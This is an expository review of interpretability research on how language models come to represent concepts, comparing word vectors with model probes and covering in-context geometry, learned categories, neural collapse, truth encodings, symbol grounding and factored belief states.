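In a rival explanation, Kiho Park and colleagues argued that a useful concept vector should let one change a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. This requires the step from "animal" to "bird" to be at right angles to the "animal" vector, which is roughly what they found in language models. But Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from vectors they built from the decay curve alone, so the right angles aren't evidence that training shaped the vectors for this purpose. Nava and Wyart go further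 and say that function doesn't drive the geometry at all. That seems too strong for Gemma, where they show that co-occurrence predicts the geometry but don't rule out other causes.

### What fixed word vectors already contain

If co-occurrence is enough to produce this geometry, plain word vectors should do well on the tests used to look for knowledge of the world in language models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated four published analyses with word vectors in place of a language model's activations. The paper represents each name, sentence or story as the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and any effect of context.

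Two of the cases came from Gurnee and Tegmark, who found in 2024 that linear probes on the language model Llama-2 could predict where places are and when historical figures died. Barenholtz used their 39,585 places and 37,539 people, and scored the probes by *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. Probes on averaged word vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Probes on Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

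Part of that gap comes from names. The average of the vectors for "New" and "York" isn't the vector of a city. So Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article and therefore for one particular place or person. On the items for which such a vector exists, the results were:

| | Places: *R*², latitude / longitude | Places: median error | People: *R*² | People: median error |
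|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

By *R*², the article vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates, but Pythia's median error for places is half as large as theirs. The comparison also unfairly favors the article vectors, because a language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough, and doesn't claim that the comparison is fair.

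Barenholtz attributes most of the language models' remaining advantage to coarse sorting of places by country and people by century. Guessing the average location of a place's true country gives an *R*² of 0.96, and guessing the average for a person's true century gives 1.00, so a model can score very well without anything like a map or a timeline. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people of one century share events, so a richer record of word associations should improve this sorting. Within countries, predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe.

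Some of Llama-2's ordering of places within countries is harder to explain this way. After everything predictable from a place's country was removed from the activations, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 contains some geography that isn't linearly available in those vectors. This geography could still come from associations, since Llama-2 learned from far more text and can combine words in context.

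The probes also failed on whole continents left out of their training data, where every representation did worse than guessing the average location. This is a harsh test, because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate far west. For periods of history left out of training, Pythia and Llama-2 did slightly better than guessing the average, with *R*² of 0.11 and 0.19, while the static vectors did worse.

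The other two cases concern inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported a "pain axis" in 25 language models, a direction that separates sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" from sentences about fear, bad news or neutral events. For a randomly chosen pain sentence and control sentence, averaged word vectors give the pain sentence the higher score 85 to 88% of the time, compared with 91 to 100% for the language models and 73% for keyword counts. Word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, at 66 to 71%, while every language model could separate the two.

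For emotions, Barenholtz followed a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that used stories conveying an emotion without naming it. The original stories weren't available, so the test used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions. Word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of new stories, compared with 8% by chance. Even the vectors of the twelve emotion words alone, with no stories to learn from, got 28 to 33%. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" can still mention arrest, unemployment and divorce, which tend to appear in the same texts as that word.

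These comparisons don't show whether a language model uses the information the probe detects. The studies of pain and emotion also reported that pushing activations along the pain and emotion directions changed the models' behavior. Word vectors have no behavior to change, so they can't serve as a baseline for this evidence, and Barenholtz leaves it out of the argument.

### New geometry within a single prompt

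Word vectors are fixed once training ends, but a language model can also pick up co-occurrence from its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt didn't mention the grid, and the model's weights didn't change.

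After about 1,400 words, the average activations for the 16 words formed a recognisable grid. In a second experiment, with ten words on a ring, the prompt contained only pairs of neighbours in random order, and the activations still formed a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

To follow the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations **h** of every pair of neighbours:

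*E* = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖²

Here *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, falls as neighbours move closer together. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a permitted next word. That timing fits the idea that the model needs the geometry for the task, but an induction head could also solve much of the task by copying a word's earlier neighbours, without representing the grid. Better evidence comes from a preliminary experiment in which altering the activations along the grid's main directions affected how well the model predicted permitted words.

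A model's existing associations can persist when the prompt contradicts them. In one experiment, the prompt placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The two strongest directions in the model's activations still showed the days in their usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the scrambled order, so an analysis of only the two strongest directions would have missed the geometry that matched the task.

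Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model works out how often words co-occur in the prompt and does something like factorising the resulting matrix. Their theory predicts that a flat grid will keep its shape in the middle and become distorted at the edges, as it does in the activations. Park and colleagues instead attribute the distortion to frequency, since a random walk visits each of the four central words twice as often as each corner. A walk that visited all the words equally often could help decide between the two explanations.

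### When a hidden cause makes the table

There is still a good argument for the composition explanation, since something must cause the co-occurrence. Karkada and colleagues' own account of the months is a small example of data produced by a hidden process, because it treats the season as a hidden variable and words as independent once we know the season.

In the shape data, the two descriptions agree closely. Sharing a colour multiplies the chance rate at which two tokens appear in the same line by 1.64, and differing in colour multiplies it by 0.36. Sharing or differing in shape class has the same effects. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the table of log rates is the sum of a colour table and a shape table. Apart from the overall average, its only eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are one that separates red from blue and one that separates round from cornered. Both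 have an eigenvalue of 6.07.

A model that only factorises this table will therefore find the plane that contains both hidden settings, colour and roundness. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the factorisation doesn't distinguish those two directions from any other pair of axes in the plane. If the preference for a colour were stronger than the preference for a shape class, the eigenvalues would differ and fix the axes.

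Fixed vectors can provide the belief state here. Each red token adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the log odds that the line is mostly red, and each blue token subtracts the same amount. After 1 3 4 the log odds are 6.6, which is the 99.9% probability from earlier. Adding these numbers gives the exact log odds because the order of the tokens in a line doesn't matter. Once a triangle followed by a square makes a house, order matters, but a sum of fixed vectors is the same for 4 3 as for 3 4.

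## Regularities that token co-occurrence does not contain

A table of pair counts also omits order, since it records only which tokens appear together. Researchers can therefore test whether co-occurrence is enough by training a network on an artificial language in which a category depends on how tokens are arranged. If the network learns the category, it must have used information that the pair counts don't contain.

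### Categories that depend on an arrangement

Wang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Oxford built such a language from 180 tokens in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026). Categories A, B, M and N have 20 tokens each, and the other 100 tokens, labeled U, are noise. Every line has seven tokens. Some lines contain the pattern BAA and one M token, and others contain the pattern ABA and one N token. Both patterns have two A tokens and one B token, so M tokens share lines with A and B tokens exactly as often as N tokens do.

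If these were the only lines, M and N would never meet, and pair counts would separate them for that reason. To prevent this, the researchers added a compensation set of lines without any A or B tokens. The full mixture looks like this, with each letter standing for any token of its category:

| Share of lines | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | BAA and an M | M U B A A U U |
| 20% | ABA and an N | U A B A U U N |
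| 16% | an M and an N | U N U U M U U |
| 4% | an M only | U U U U M U U |
| 4% | an N only | N U U U U U U |
| 36% | noise only | U U U U U U U |

M appears in 20 + 16 + 4 = 40% of lines, and so does N. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 40% × 40% = 16% of lines, which is exactly what happens.

The main model was an eight-layer transformer that learned to fill in two hidden tokens per line. To see which categories it had formed, Wang and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the vectors that the tokens supply to the first attention layer, before context can affect them. The A and B tokens formed separate clusters after about 4,000 training steps, while the M and N tokens still shared one, which had split by step 39,200. In a smaller model the two separations came at steps 3,600 and 32,800, and in a larger one at 6,400 and 48,600.

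In a control language, ABA replaces every BAA, so M and N both accompany the same pattern. A model trained on this language for 15 times as long separated A from B but never M from N. The compensation set leaves a clue to the M/N distinction, because no line contains two M tokens or two N tokens. In principle, one could sort the tokens by which ones never appear on the same line. The control language has the same clue, which evidently wasn't enough for the model to separate M from N.

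But the control leaves another clue in place. A B comes directly after the M in a fifth of the BAA lines, but never directly after the N in the ABA lines, because that pattern starts with an A. A model could therefore distinguish M from N by counting neighbouring pairs, without learning the whole pattern. Replacing BAA removes both this clue and the pattern, so the clusters alone don't show which one the model relied on.

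A completion test gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues hid the two places where the missing A could go, leaving ? B A ?. If the line contains an M, the A belongs in the second gap, and if it contains an N, in the first. They tested 100 models with different random starting weights on the tenth of the data that the models hadn't seen, and the average probability of an A in the correct gap approached 1.

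Pair counts help much less here, even if they include position. In the line N U ? B A ? U, the A belongs in third place. In the training language, an N in first place accompanies an A in third place exactly as often as an A in sixth place, so a model has to combine the N with the position of the B. It can't have memorised the answer either, because each of the 320,000 combinations of three pattern tokens and one M or N occurs only once in the data set.

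The stages of learning overlapped more in these runs than the clusters suggest. The models generally learned to complete BAA and ABA before they learned the link to M and N, but they started learning the link as soon as they began to detect the patterns. Wang and colleagues conclude that a learned pattern becomes a new unit and that the model then tracks what appears with it. They suggest that this could repeat, with a pattern and its M or N forming part of a larger pattern, but the experiment tests only one level.

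### How long learned categories last

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, the same group (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) trained models on a language in which an N token always follows an M, and a Q token always follows a P. Each category has 50 tokens, and each of the 5,000 possible pairs occurs once, with a tenth of the lines held back for testing. The models soon assigned almost all probability to N tokens after an M, even for pairs absent from the training data.

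The researchers then gave the models vectors that belong to no token, taken from the straight line between the average M vector and the average P vector. The models predicted N tokens near the M end and Q tokens near the P end, with a smooth change in between. A category in these models is therefore a region of the space of possible vectors, and its tokens are points inside that region.

This structure didn't always last. In the largest model it was present by step 300, had weakened by step 76,000, and later disappeared, so that even the average M vector no longer led to N tokens. Training ran for 500,000 steps, about 4,000 passes through the same 8,000 lines.

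A second language shows how much learning categories and memorising combinations each reduce a model's loss. Each line contains one token from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and one U token at the start or the end. Each category has ten tokens. A model that guesses evenly among all 60 tokens has a loss of 6 log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per line. A model that has learned the categories and their order has a loss of 1 + 6 log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. The training data contained half of the possible ABCDE combinations, so also memorising which half would reduce the loss by one more bit.

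Every model at first improved equally on familiar and new lines, which makes sense because there were 14.5 bits to gain from learning the categories and one from memorising. Later, the two larger models kept improving on familiar lines but got worse on new ones, while the smallest stayed close to 20.93 bits on both. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Morris and colleagues' proposal that language models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise. In an earlier study, *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (2026), Wang and the same two colleagues also found that transformers learn the most abstract regularities first, apply them too widely, and then learn the more local ones.

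### Contexts that share no next token

Classifiers have a more extreme form of this late loss of structure, called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. If training continues long enough, all examples with the same label end up with the same activations in the last layer. All labels also end up equally far apart, so a picture of a car is as far from a picture of a truck as from a picture of a dog. With eight labels, the angle between any two is about 98 degrees.

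Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, argue that this is a puzzle for language models. In the usual co-occurrence account, two contexts get similar activations because the same words can follow both. But a long passage usually appears only once in the training text, followed by a single token. When every context has only one label (here, the next token), the theory of neural collapse predicts that the activations will not reflect similarities between contexts with different labels.

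To study this, they trained transformers on three languages in which each context has exactly one label. In the simplest, an input consists of a unique ID number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape. For example, the label for "768, dark red, small circle" is RED_CIRCLE. There are two colours, four shapes and 800 inputs. Each of the eight labels is a separate token, so the labels themselves don't show that a red circle has anything in common with a red square.

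Zhao and colleagues compared three matrices, each with an entry for every pair of inputs:

| Matrix | Entry for a pair of inputs |
|---|---|
| Semantic | the number of attributes they share: 2, 1 or 0 |
| Collapsed | 1 if they have the same label, otherwise 0 |
| Empirical | the inner product of their last-layer activations |

At each point in training, Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation of the empirical matrix with the semantic matrix and with the collapsed matrix. The latter two are correlated because inputs with the same label share both attributes, so even a fully collapsed network would have a correlation of 5/7, or about 0.71, with the semantic matrix. Early in training, some models had a correlation close to 1 with the semantic matrix, which label clusters can't explain. The researchers also compared only inputs with different labels and found that, early on, these were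 more similar if they shared a colour or shape.

After 30 passes through the data, an eight-layer model had grouped inputs by shared attributes. After 10,000 passes, this grouping had weakened and the activations had moved towards the collapsed arrangement. Larger models showed both stages more clearly, even though they had more room to keep all eight labels apart, so a shortage of capacity doesn't explain the early grouping.

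The second language has inputs like simple sentences, in which the subject's class and the verb's class together determine the object's class. Ten subject classes and ten verb classes give 100 object classes, and the verb classes differ widely in frequency. Again, the grouping by shared classes appeared early and then weakened, although the final activations didn't collapse completely.

In the third language, brackets mark a tree, and the label belongs to the same class as the nearest token that c-commands it. In linguistics, a token c-commands everything else under the node directly above it. That token's position varies between inputs, so a model has to use the tree to find it. The grouping peaked later here, and models with narrow layers kept more of it to the end.

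A much simpler model shows the same rise and fall. It adds the vectors of the input tokens, rescales the sum to length 1, and predicts the label from the result. During training, every input that contains "dark red" moves that token's vector towards the vector of the input's label. Over the whole data set, "dark red" and "light red" both move towards all four red labels, so the two become similar. Zhao and colleagues prove that the first training step favours this kind of grouping under certain starting conditions. They also prove that the lowest possible loss requires the collapsed arrangement. If the model doesn't rescale the sum, the grouping by attributes remains.

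This explanation depends on co-occurrence. Each full input has only one label, but its parts appear with several. "Dark red" appears with all four red labels and never with a blue one, so a table of input tokens against labels would be enough to separate red from blue. The experiments show that different contexts don't need to share a next token, as long as they share tokens that predict related labels. This removes an objection to the co-occurrence account about long contexts, but it isn't evidence that models learn anything beyond pair counts.

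It's also unclear how much of the collapse carries over to language models, which usually see most of their training text only a few times. But many short contexts in that text, such as the first three words of a sentence, recur with different continuations. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether these contexts help produce the grouping.

### Inferring whether a speaker is reliable

In the BAA language, a pattern predicts a token, but a pattern can also predict another pattern. Linear probes can often distinguish true from false statements in a language model's activations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, proposes why this distinction would help with prediction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then a model that recognises a false statement can better predict the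 next statement.

Their evidence for this pattern in real text is fairly weak. In 2,913 articles with labelled events, 2.1% of events were labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an event happened according to the text. If an article correctly reports that a strike didn't take place, the strike is labelled "certainly false", so the figures don't directly measure how often false claims cluster.

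The main experiment uses sequences of four tokens, *x y x′ y′*, where *x* and *x′* are subjects and *y* and *y′* are attributes. For example, *x* could be "the capital of France" and *y* could be "Paris". Each subject has one correct attribute, *g*(*x*). With probability ρ the sequence is true, meaning both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random.

If each subject has its own attribute, pair counts contain only the individual facts. "Paris" is equally common in true and false sequences, so no single token indicates that a sequence is false. The two attributes are independent of each other, as are the two subjects. The only additional regularity is that a match between *x* and *y* predicts a match between *x′* and *y′*, which involves all four tokens.

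We can calculate how much a model gains from knowing whether the sequence is true. When there are many possible attributes, this knowledge lowers the loss on *y′* by

*H*(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 when half the sequences are true, but only 0.056 when 99% are. When all of them are true, it is zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a transformer with a single attention layer can detect a mismatch. In the simplest version, the layer averages over the tokens read so far. Training gives each subject and attribute a contribution with two parts:

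| Token | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| France | −α₁(France) + β₁(Paris) |
| Paris | α₂(France) − β₂(Paris) |
| Rome | α₂(Italy) − β₂(Rome) |

After "France Paris", the contributions largely cancel, leaving a squared length of (α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)². After "France Rome", all four parts point in different directions, and the squared length is α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂². If all the strengths are 1, the lengths are 0 and 2.

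Layer normalisation then divides the whole activation vector, including the model's prediction for the second subject, by the vector's length. The vector is shorter after a true statement than after a false one, so the division leaves a stronger prediction, and the model becomes more confident in the attribute it has memorised. Normalisation also allows a linear probe to separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can do this at the first attribute without normalisation.

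They then trained a one-layer model in full, with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. Probes could detect false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was sudden. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement, which lowered its loss. So the model had to learn which attribute belongs to which subject before it could learn that matches predict other matches, much as the Oxford models generally learned BAA and ABA before their links to M and N.

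The same two stages occurred in small transformers trained on English sentences that the researchers had paired by truth. In Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary text, memorisation and the probe's success increased together over a much longer period, although the probe kept improving after memorisation slowed. There was no sign that layer normalisation produced the distinction in that model, so larger models may compute it another way.

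Llama-3-8B responds to the reliability of its context. The probability of the correct answer to a factual question was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the layer 11 activations along the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones generally raised that probability again. This shows that the direction affects the model's predictions, but it doesn't show that the model learned the direction because false statements cluster together in the training text. In these experiments, "true" means only that a statement agrees with what is most common in the data.

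### Words and the things they describe

A child has to learn that the word "book" goes with the books they see. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) set up a version of this problem with text alone. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what is happening in the room. Each word has one token in speech and an unrelated token in the notes, so the model has to learn that the two tokens for "book" correspond.

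The test used 100 nouns in new sentences. For "book", the notes might mention either a book or a toy, and the speech might be "I love this", with "book" as the word to predict. The grounding information gain is the loss on the spoken token when the notes mention a different object, minus the loss when they mention the right one. It measures how much mentioning the right object helps the model predict the word.

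At each stage of training, Wu and colleagues checked how well they could predict a noun's gain from the number of 512-token stretches of training data that contained both of its tokens. This count explained more and more of the differences in gain between nouns early in training, but later explained less, while the average gain continued to grow. Models trained on conversations about photographs showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models first rely on co-occurrence and later learn something richer.

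That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If common nouns improved first and rarer ones caught up later, the differences between nouns would shrink and the counts would explain less of what remained, even if co-occurrence were the only source of learning. The test also uses a single count for each noun, while a model can use the whole table of co-occurrence counts, including how often the book in the notes appears with the spoken words "read" or "page". Because the two codes for the same object are arbitrary, some form of co-occurrence has to link them.

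The models also learn when to use the link. In a 12-layer transformer, some attention heads in the middle layers carry information from the object in the notes to the position just before the spoken word. After 20,000 steps, switching these heads off raised the average loss on that word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads gave a loss of 4.76. These heads resemble induction heads, except that the model retrieves a different token from the one it finds.

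LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned little of this. Their small gains followed the co-occurrence counts more closely as training went on. The transformers learned from the same data, so the difference comes from the architecture. An LSTM, like Elman's networks, can't look back at the object in the notes.

### Wider token patterns or hidden parts

The BAA and truth experiments are good evidence against a narrow version of the token-pattern explanation, in which pair counts alone determine what a model learns. They don't rule out a wider version that includes more complex token patterns. "An M appears in lines where two A tokens follow a B" and "a mismatched attribute makes another mismatch more likely" are both still statements about tokens, and someone with enough data could discover either by counting, without considering how the lines were produced.

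However, the person counting would need to know what an A is. The specific combinations are too rare to count individually, so the regularity appears only after the tokens are sorted into categories, which the model has to learn for itself. The wider explanation therefore has to include statistics over learned categories and patterns as well as over tokens, which makes it harder to test. Ranking pair counts by the strength of their modes predicts what a network will learn and in what order. There are far more possible patterns among patterns, and these studies don't include a similar ranking for them.

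The composition explanation does better here because it starts from a short list of hidden variables, and we can calculate how much knowing each one would improve prediction. For the four-token sequences, knowing the truth variable improves prediction by *H*(ρ). As ρ rises towards 1, this benefit shrinks and the fully trained models take longer to encode truth. At ρ = 1 there is no benefit, and the models don't encode truth at all.

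Even so, how much a hidden variable improves prediction doesn't fully determine whether a model represents it. In the simplest model, where attention is a fixed average, the truth direction appears even when every training sequence is true and the direction doesn't improve prediction. In the one-label experiments, colour and shape are useful early on, when they help to organise the activations, but they fade while the loss is still falling.

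The colour-shape network comes closest to having the separate parts that the composition explanation predicts. If a network represents each input as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, at right angles and of equal length, the similarity of two inputs is proportional to the number of attributes they share. Some of the models showed almost exactly this pattern early in training. But counts of how often each input token occurs with each label predict the same pattern, so this result fits both explanations.

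## Predicting a world made of independent parts

In the colour-and-shape lines, the hidden settings stay the same throughout. Most hidden processes, though, change as they run, so a predictor has to keep updating its estimate of their state. The composition explanation makes its most exact claims about data from these changing processes. If we know the process that generates the tokens, we can calculate what an ideal predictor has to track and how many numbers that takes, then look for those numbers in a trained network.

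### Hidden states and belief updates

The usual way to describe such a process is with a hidden Markov model, which has states that are hidden from the predictor. At each step, the model emits a token and moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The Zero-One-Random process, for example, emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states, one for each step.

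Someone who starts reading at an unknown point can work out the state from the tokens:

| Tokens so far | A 0 is due | A 1 is due | A random bit is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 1 in the second row came either from the step that always emits a 1 or from the random step, which emits a 1 half the time. The first possibility is twice as likely, and it would make the next bit random. If another 1 follows, the first 1 can't have come from the random step, because a 0 always follows that step. The second 1 was therefore the random bit, and a 0 comes next.

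In general, when a token *x* arrives, the belief state **b** changes to

**b**′ = **b** *T*(*x*) / (**b** *T*(*x*) **1**)

Here **b** lists the probabilities of the states. The table *T*(*x*) gives, for every pair of states, the probability that the process emits *x* while moving from the first to the second. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

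A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. After either 1 0 or 0 1, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that has a 75% chance of being 1 if the context was 1 0, and is never 1 if the context was 0 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such beliefs in their activations. Their main process, Mess3, has three tokens and three states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs its sequences can produce form a fractal in this triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations in the model's last layer reproduced the fractal, and it worked about as well on inputs left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the middle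 of the triangle, so fitting a map can't create the fractal by itself.

Their second process matters more for the dispute about token patterns. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No two tokens are correlated, so a model can't learn anything from pair counts. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the process, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched the distances between true beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find this geometry, perhaps because the last layer needs only the information that helps predict the next token.

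Even very long training doesn't produce perfect beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The error of a linear probe for the beliefs fell roughly as a power of the number of steps, and so did the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. In a single run of 100 million steps, however, the probe's error eventually rose and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute these beliefs exactly, so it may converge to an approximation. Farrugia-Roberts claims only that improvement in the beliefs correlates with improvement in prediction.

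### When separate beliefs are enough

Suppose two processes run side by side. Each is either off or on, with equal probability at the start. When a process is off, it always emits a 1, then switches on half the time. When it is on, half the time it emits a 1 and stays on, and otherwise it emits a 0 and switches off. The model sees only a single token for each pair of bits: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11.

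| Tokens so far | First on | Second on | Both off | Only second on | Only first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| D B | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, we can calculate the last four columns by multiplying the separate probabilities, so the predictor only has to store two numbers. After D, for example, the probability that both are on is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

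Shai and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on factored representations, derive when this works. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one list or table by every entry of another. If the joint belief is **b**₁ ⊗ **b**₂ and the table for token *x* is *T*₁(*x*) ⊗ *T*₂(*x*), then

(**b**₁ ⊗ **b**₂)(*T*₁(*x*) ⊗ *T*₂(*x*)) = **b**₁*T*₁(*x*) ⊗ **b**₂*T*₂(*x*)

Dividing the right-hand side by its total gives the product of the two separately updated beliefs. So if the belief starts as a product and every token's table is a tensor product, the belief remains a product after every token. A belief about three states takes two numbers, because the three probabilities sum to 1. With *N* three-state factors, separate beliefs take 2*N* numbers (20 for ten factors), while a general belief about all combinations takes 3^*N* − 1 (59,048 for ten factors).

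The factors don't have to be independent of each other. *T*₂(*x*) can depend on the whole token, including the part that came from the first factor, so the first factor can influence the second as long as the influence passes through something visible in the tokens.

Separate tracking fails when a predictor has to average over several possible updates. Suppose that under one update each of two factors is in its first state with probability 0.9, that under the other this probability is 0.5, and that the two updates are equally likely. The joint belief is

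½ (0.9, 0.1) ⊗ (0.9, 0.1) + ½ (0.5, 0.5) ⊗ (0.5, 0.5) = (0.53, 0.17, 0.17, 0.13)

Each factor taken alone is in its first state with probability 0.7, so tracking them separately would put the probability that both are at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 instead of 0.53. Separate tracking leaves out the factors' tendency to agree. If we learned that the first factor was in its first state, the probability for the second should rise from 0.70 to 0.76, but a predictor with separate beliefs would leave it at 0.70. Here, predicting both states from the separate beliefs would give an average loss only 0.018 above the minimum.

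### Five factors behind 433 tokens

To find out which representation transformers learn, Shai and colleagues combined five hidden processes. Three were copies of Mess3, which emits one of three symbols at each step, and two were copies of Bloch Walk, which emits one of four. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate Bloch Walk, but two varying numbers are enough to summarise its past. They encoded each combination of five symbols, one from each process, as a single token. This gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence.

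The codes don't indicate that there are five factors. A model that tracks the factors separately needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks them jointly needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Activations usually vary a little in every direction, so the researchers counted how many dimensions account for 95% of the variance. By this measure, the joint representation would need 135 dimensions and the factored one would need 10.

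Before training, the activations spanned about 100 dimensions. This number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. The main model had only 120 activations at each position, too few for the full joint representation, but models with up to 480 also learned the factored one. Results were similar when the sequences had 33 or 101 tokens instead of the original 8.

A linear map could recover all five beliefs from the activations. But a linear map can also recover each factor's belief from a joint belief, so this result alone doesn't show that the model separates the factors. The researchers therefore also tested whether each factor has its own directions, at right angles to the others. They varied one factor's symbols while keeping the other four sequences fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations changed. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted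 separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped little.

That count can't show that the factors' directions are at right angles, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A second measurement uses the angles between two factors' directions to score their overlap, from 0 for right angles to 1 for complete overlap. Over training, the score fell markedly for all ten pairs of factors, though only for each factor's two strongest directions. Those two directions also contained most of the geometry expected for that factor's beliefs.

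The separation begins in the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. After training, these vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, as we would expect if each were a sum of five parts, one per factor. Three factors have three symbols each and need two dimensions apiece, while the other two have four symbols each and need three, which makes 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Different dimensions separated the symbols of different factors.

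This part of the result also fits the token-pattern explanation. Because the factors are independent, the rate at which one token follows another, relative to chance, is the product of five separate rates. Its logarithm is a sum of five tables, just as the log co-occurrence rates in the shape data are the sum of a colour table and a shape table. Pair counts are therefore enough to reveal the symbols. A model needs more than pair counts to track the beliefs, because they depend on the order of all earlier tokens.

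In another experiment, the factors formed a chain, with each factor's behaviour depending on the symbol the previous factor had just emitted. The factors were no longer independent, but each token still revealed all five symbols, so keeping a separate belief about each factor lost no information. The model again learned all five beliefs and represented them in 10 dimensions.

### Factoring when it costs accuracy

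The most surprising experiment used data for which separate beliefs about each factor are not enough. After the five independent factors produced a token, a noisy channel sometimes replaced it with a random one. The predictor can't tell which tokens are genuine, so it has to average over both possibilities, as in the 0.53 example. This makes its beliefs about different factors correlated.

At every noise level up to 50%, the models' activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With noise of 5% or less, they stayed close to 10. With more noise, the activations later spread into additional dimensions and the models predicted better, so the models could learn the correlations.

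Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that something about the networks or their training favours a factored representation even when another fits the data better. They call the factored representation an attractor that models find quickly and leave only when the loss keeps penalising it.

The experiments don't show what causes this bias, and it may not be specific to parts. Networks often learn whatever reduces the loss most before they learn finer corrections, as in the theory of deep linear networks, where the strongest modes come first. Knowing each factor's state probably improves prediction much more than knowing how the factors correlate. If so, a network that simply learned the most useful things first would also represent the factors first. One could test this by training on data where the correlations improve prediction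 more than the individual factors do. If models still represented the factors first, that would be much better evidence of a bias toward parts.

Some of the apparent preference for separate beliefs may also come from the softmax at the output. Transformers turn their final activations into scores with a linear map, and softmax exponentiates those scores to get probabilities. With independent factors, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The scores need only 12 dimensions, however the earlier layers represent the factors. Separate beliefs are close to what this last step requires, and the main measurements used the final layer.

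The 95% threshold also makes the noise result harder to interpret, because a model could represent a correlation along directions with too little variance to be counted.

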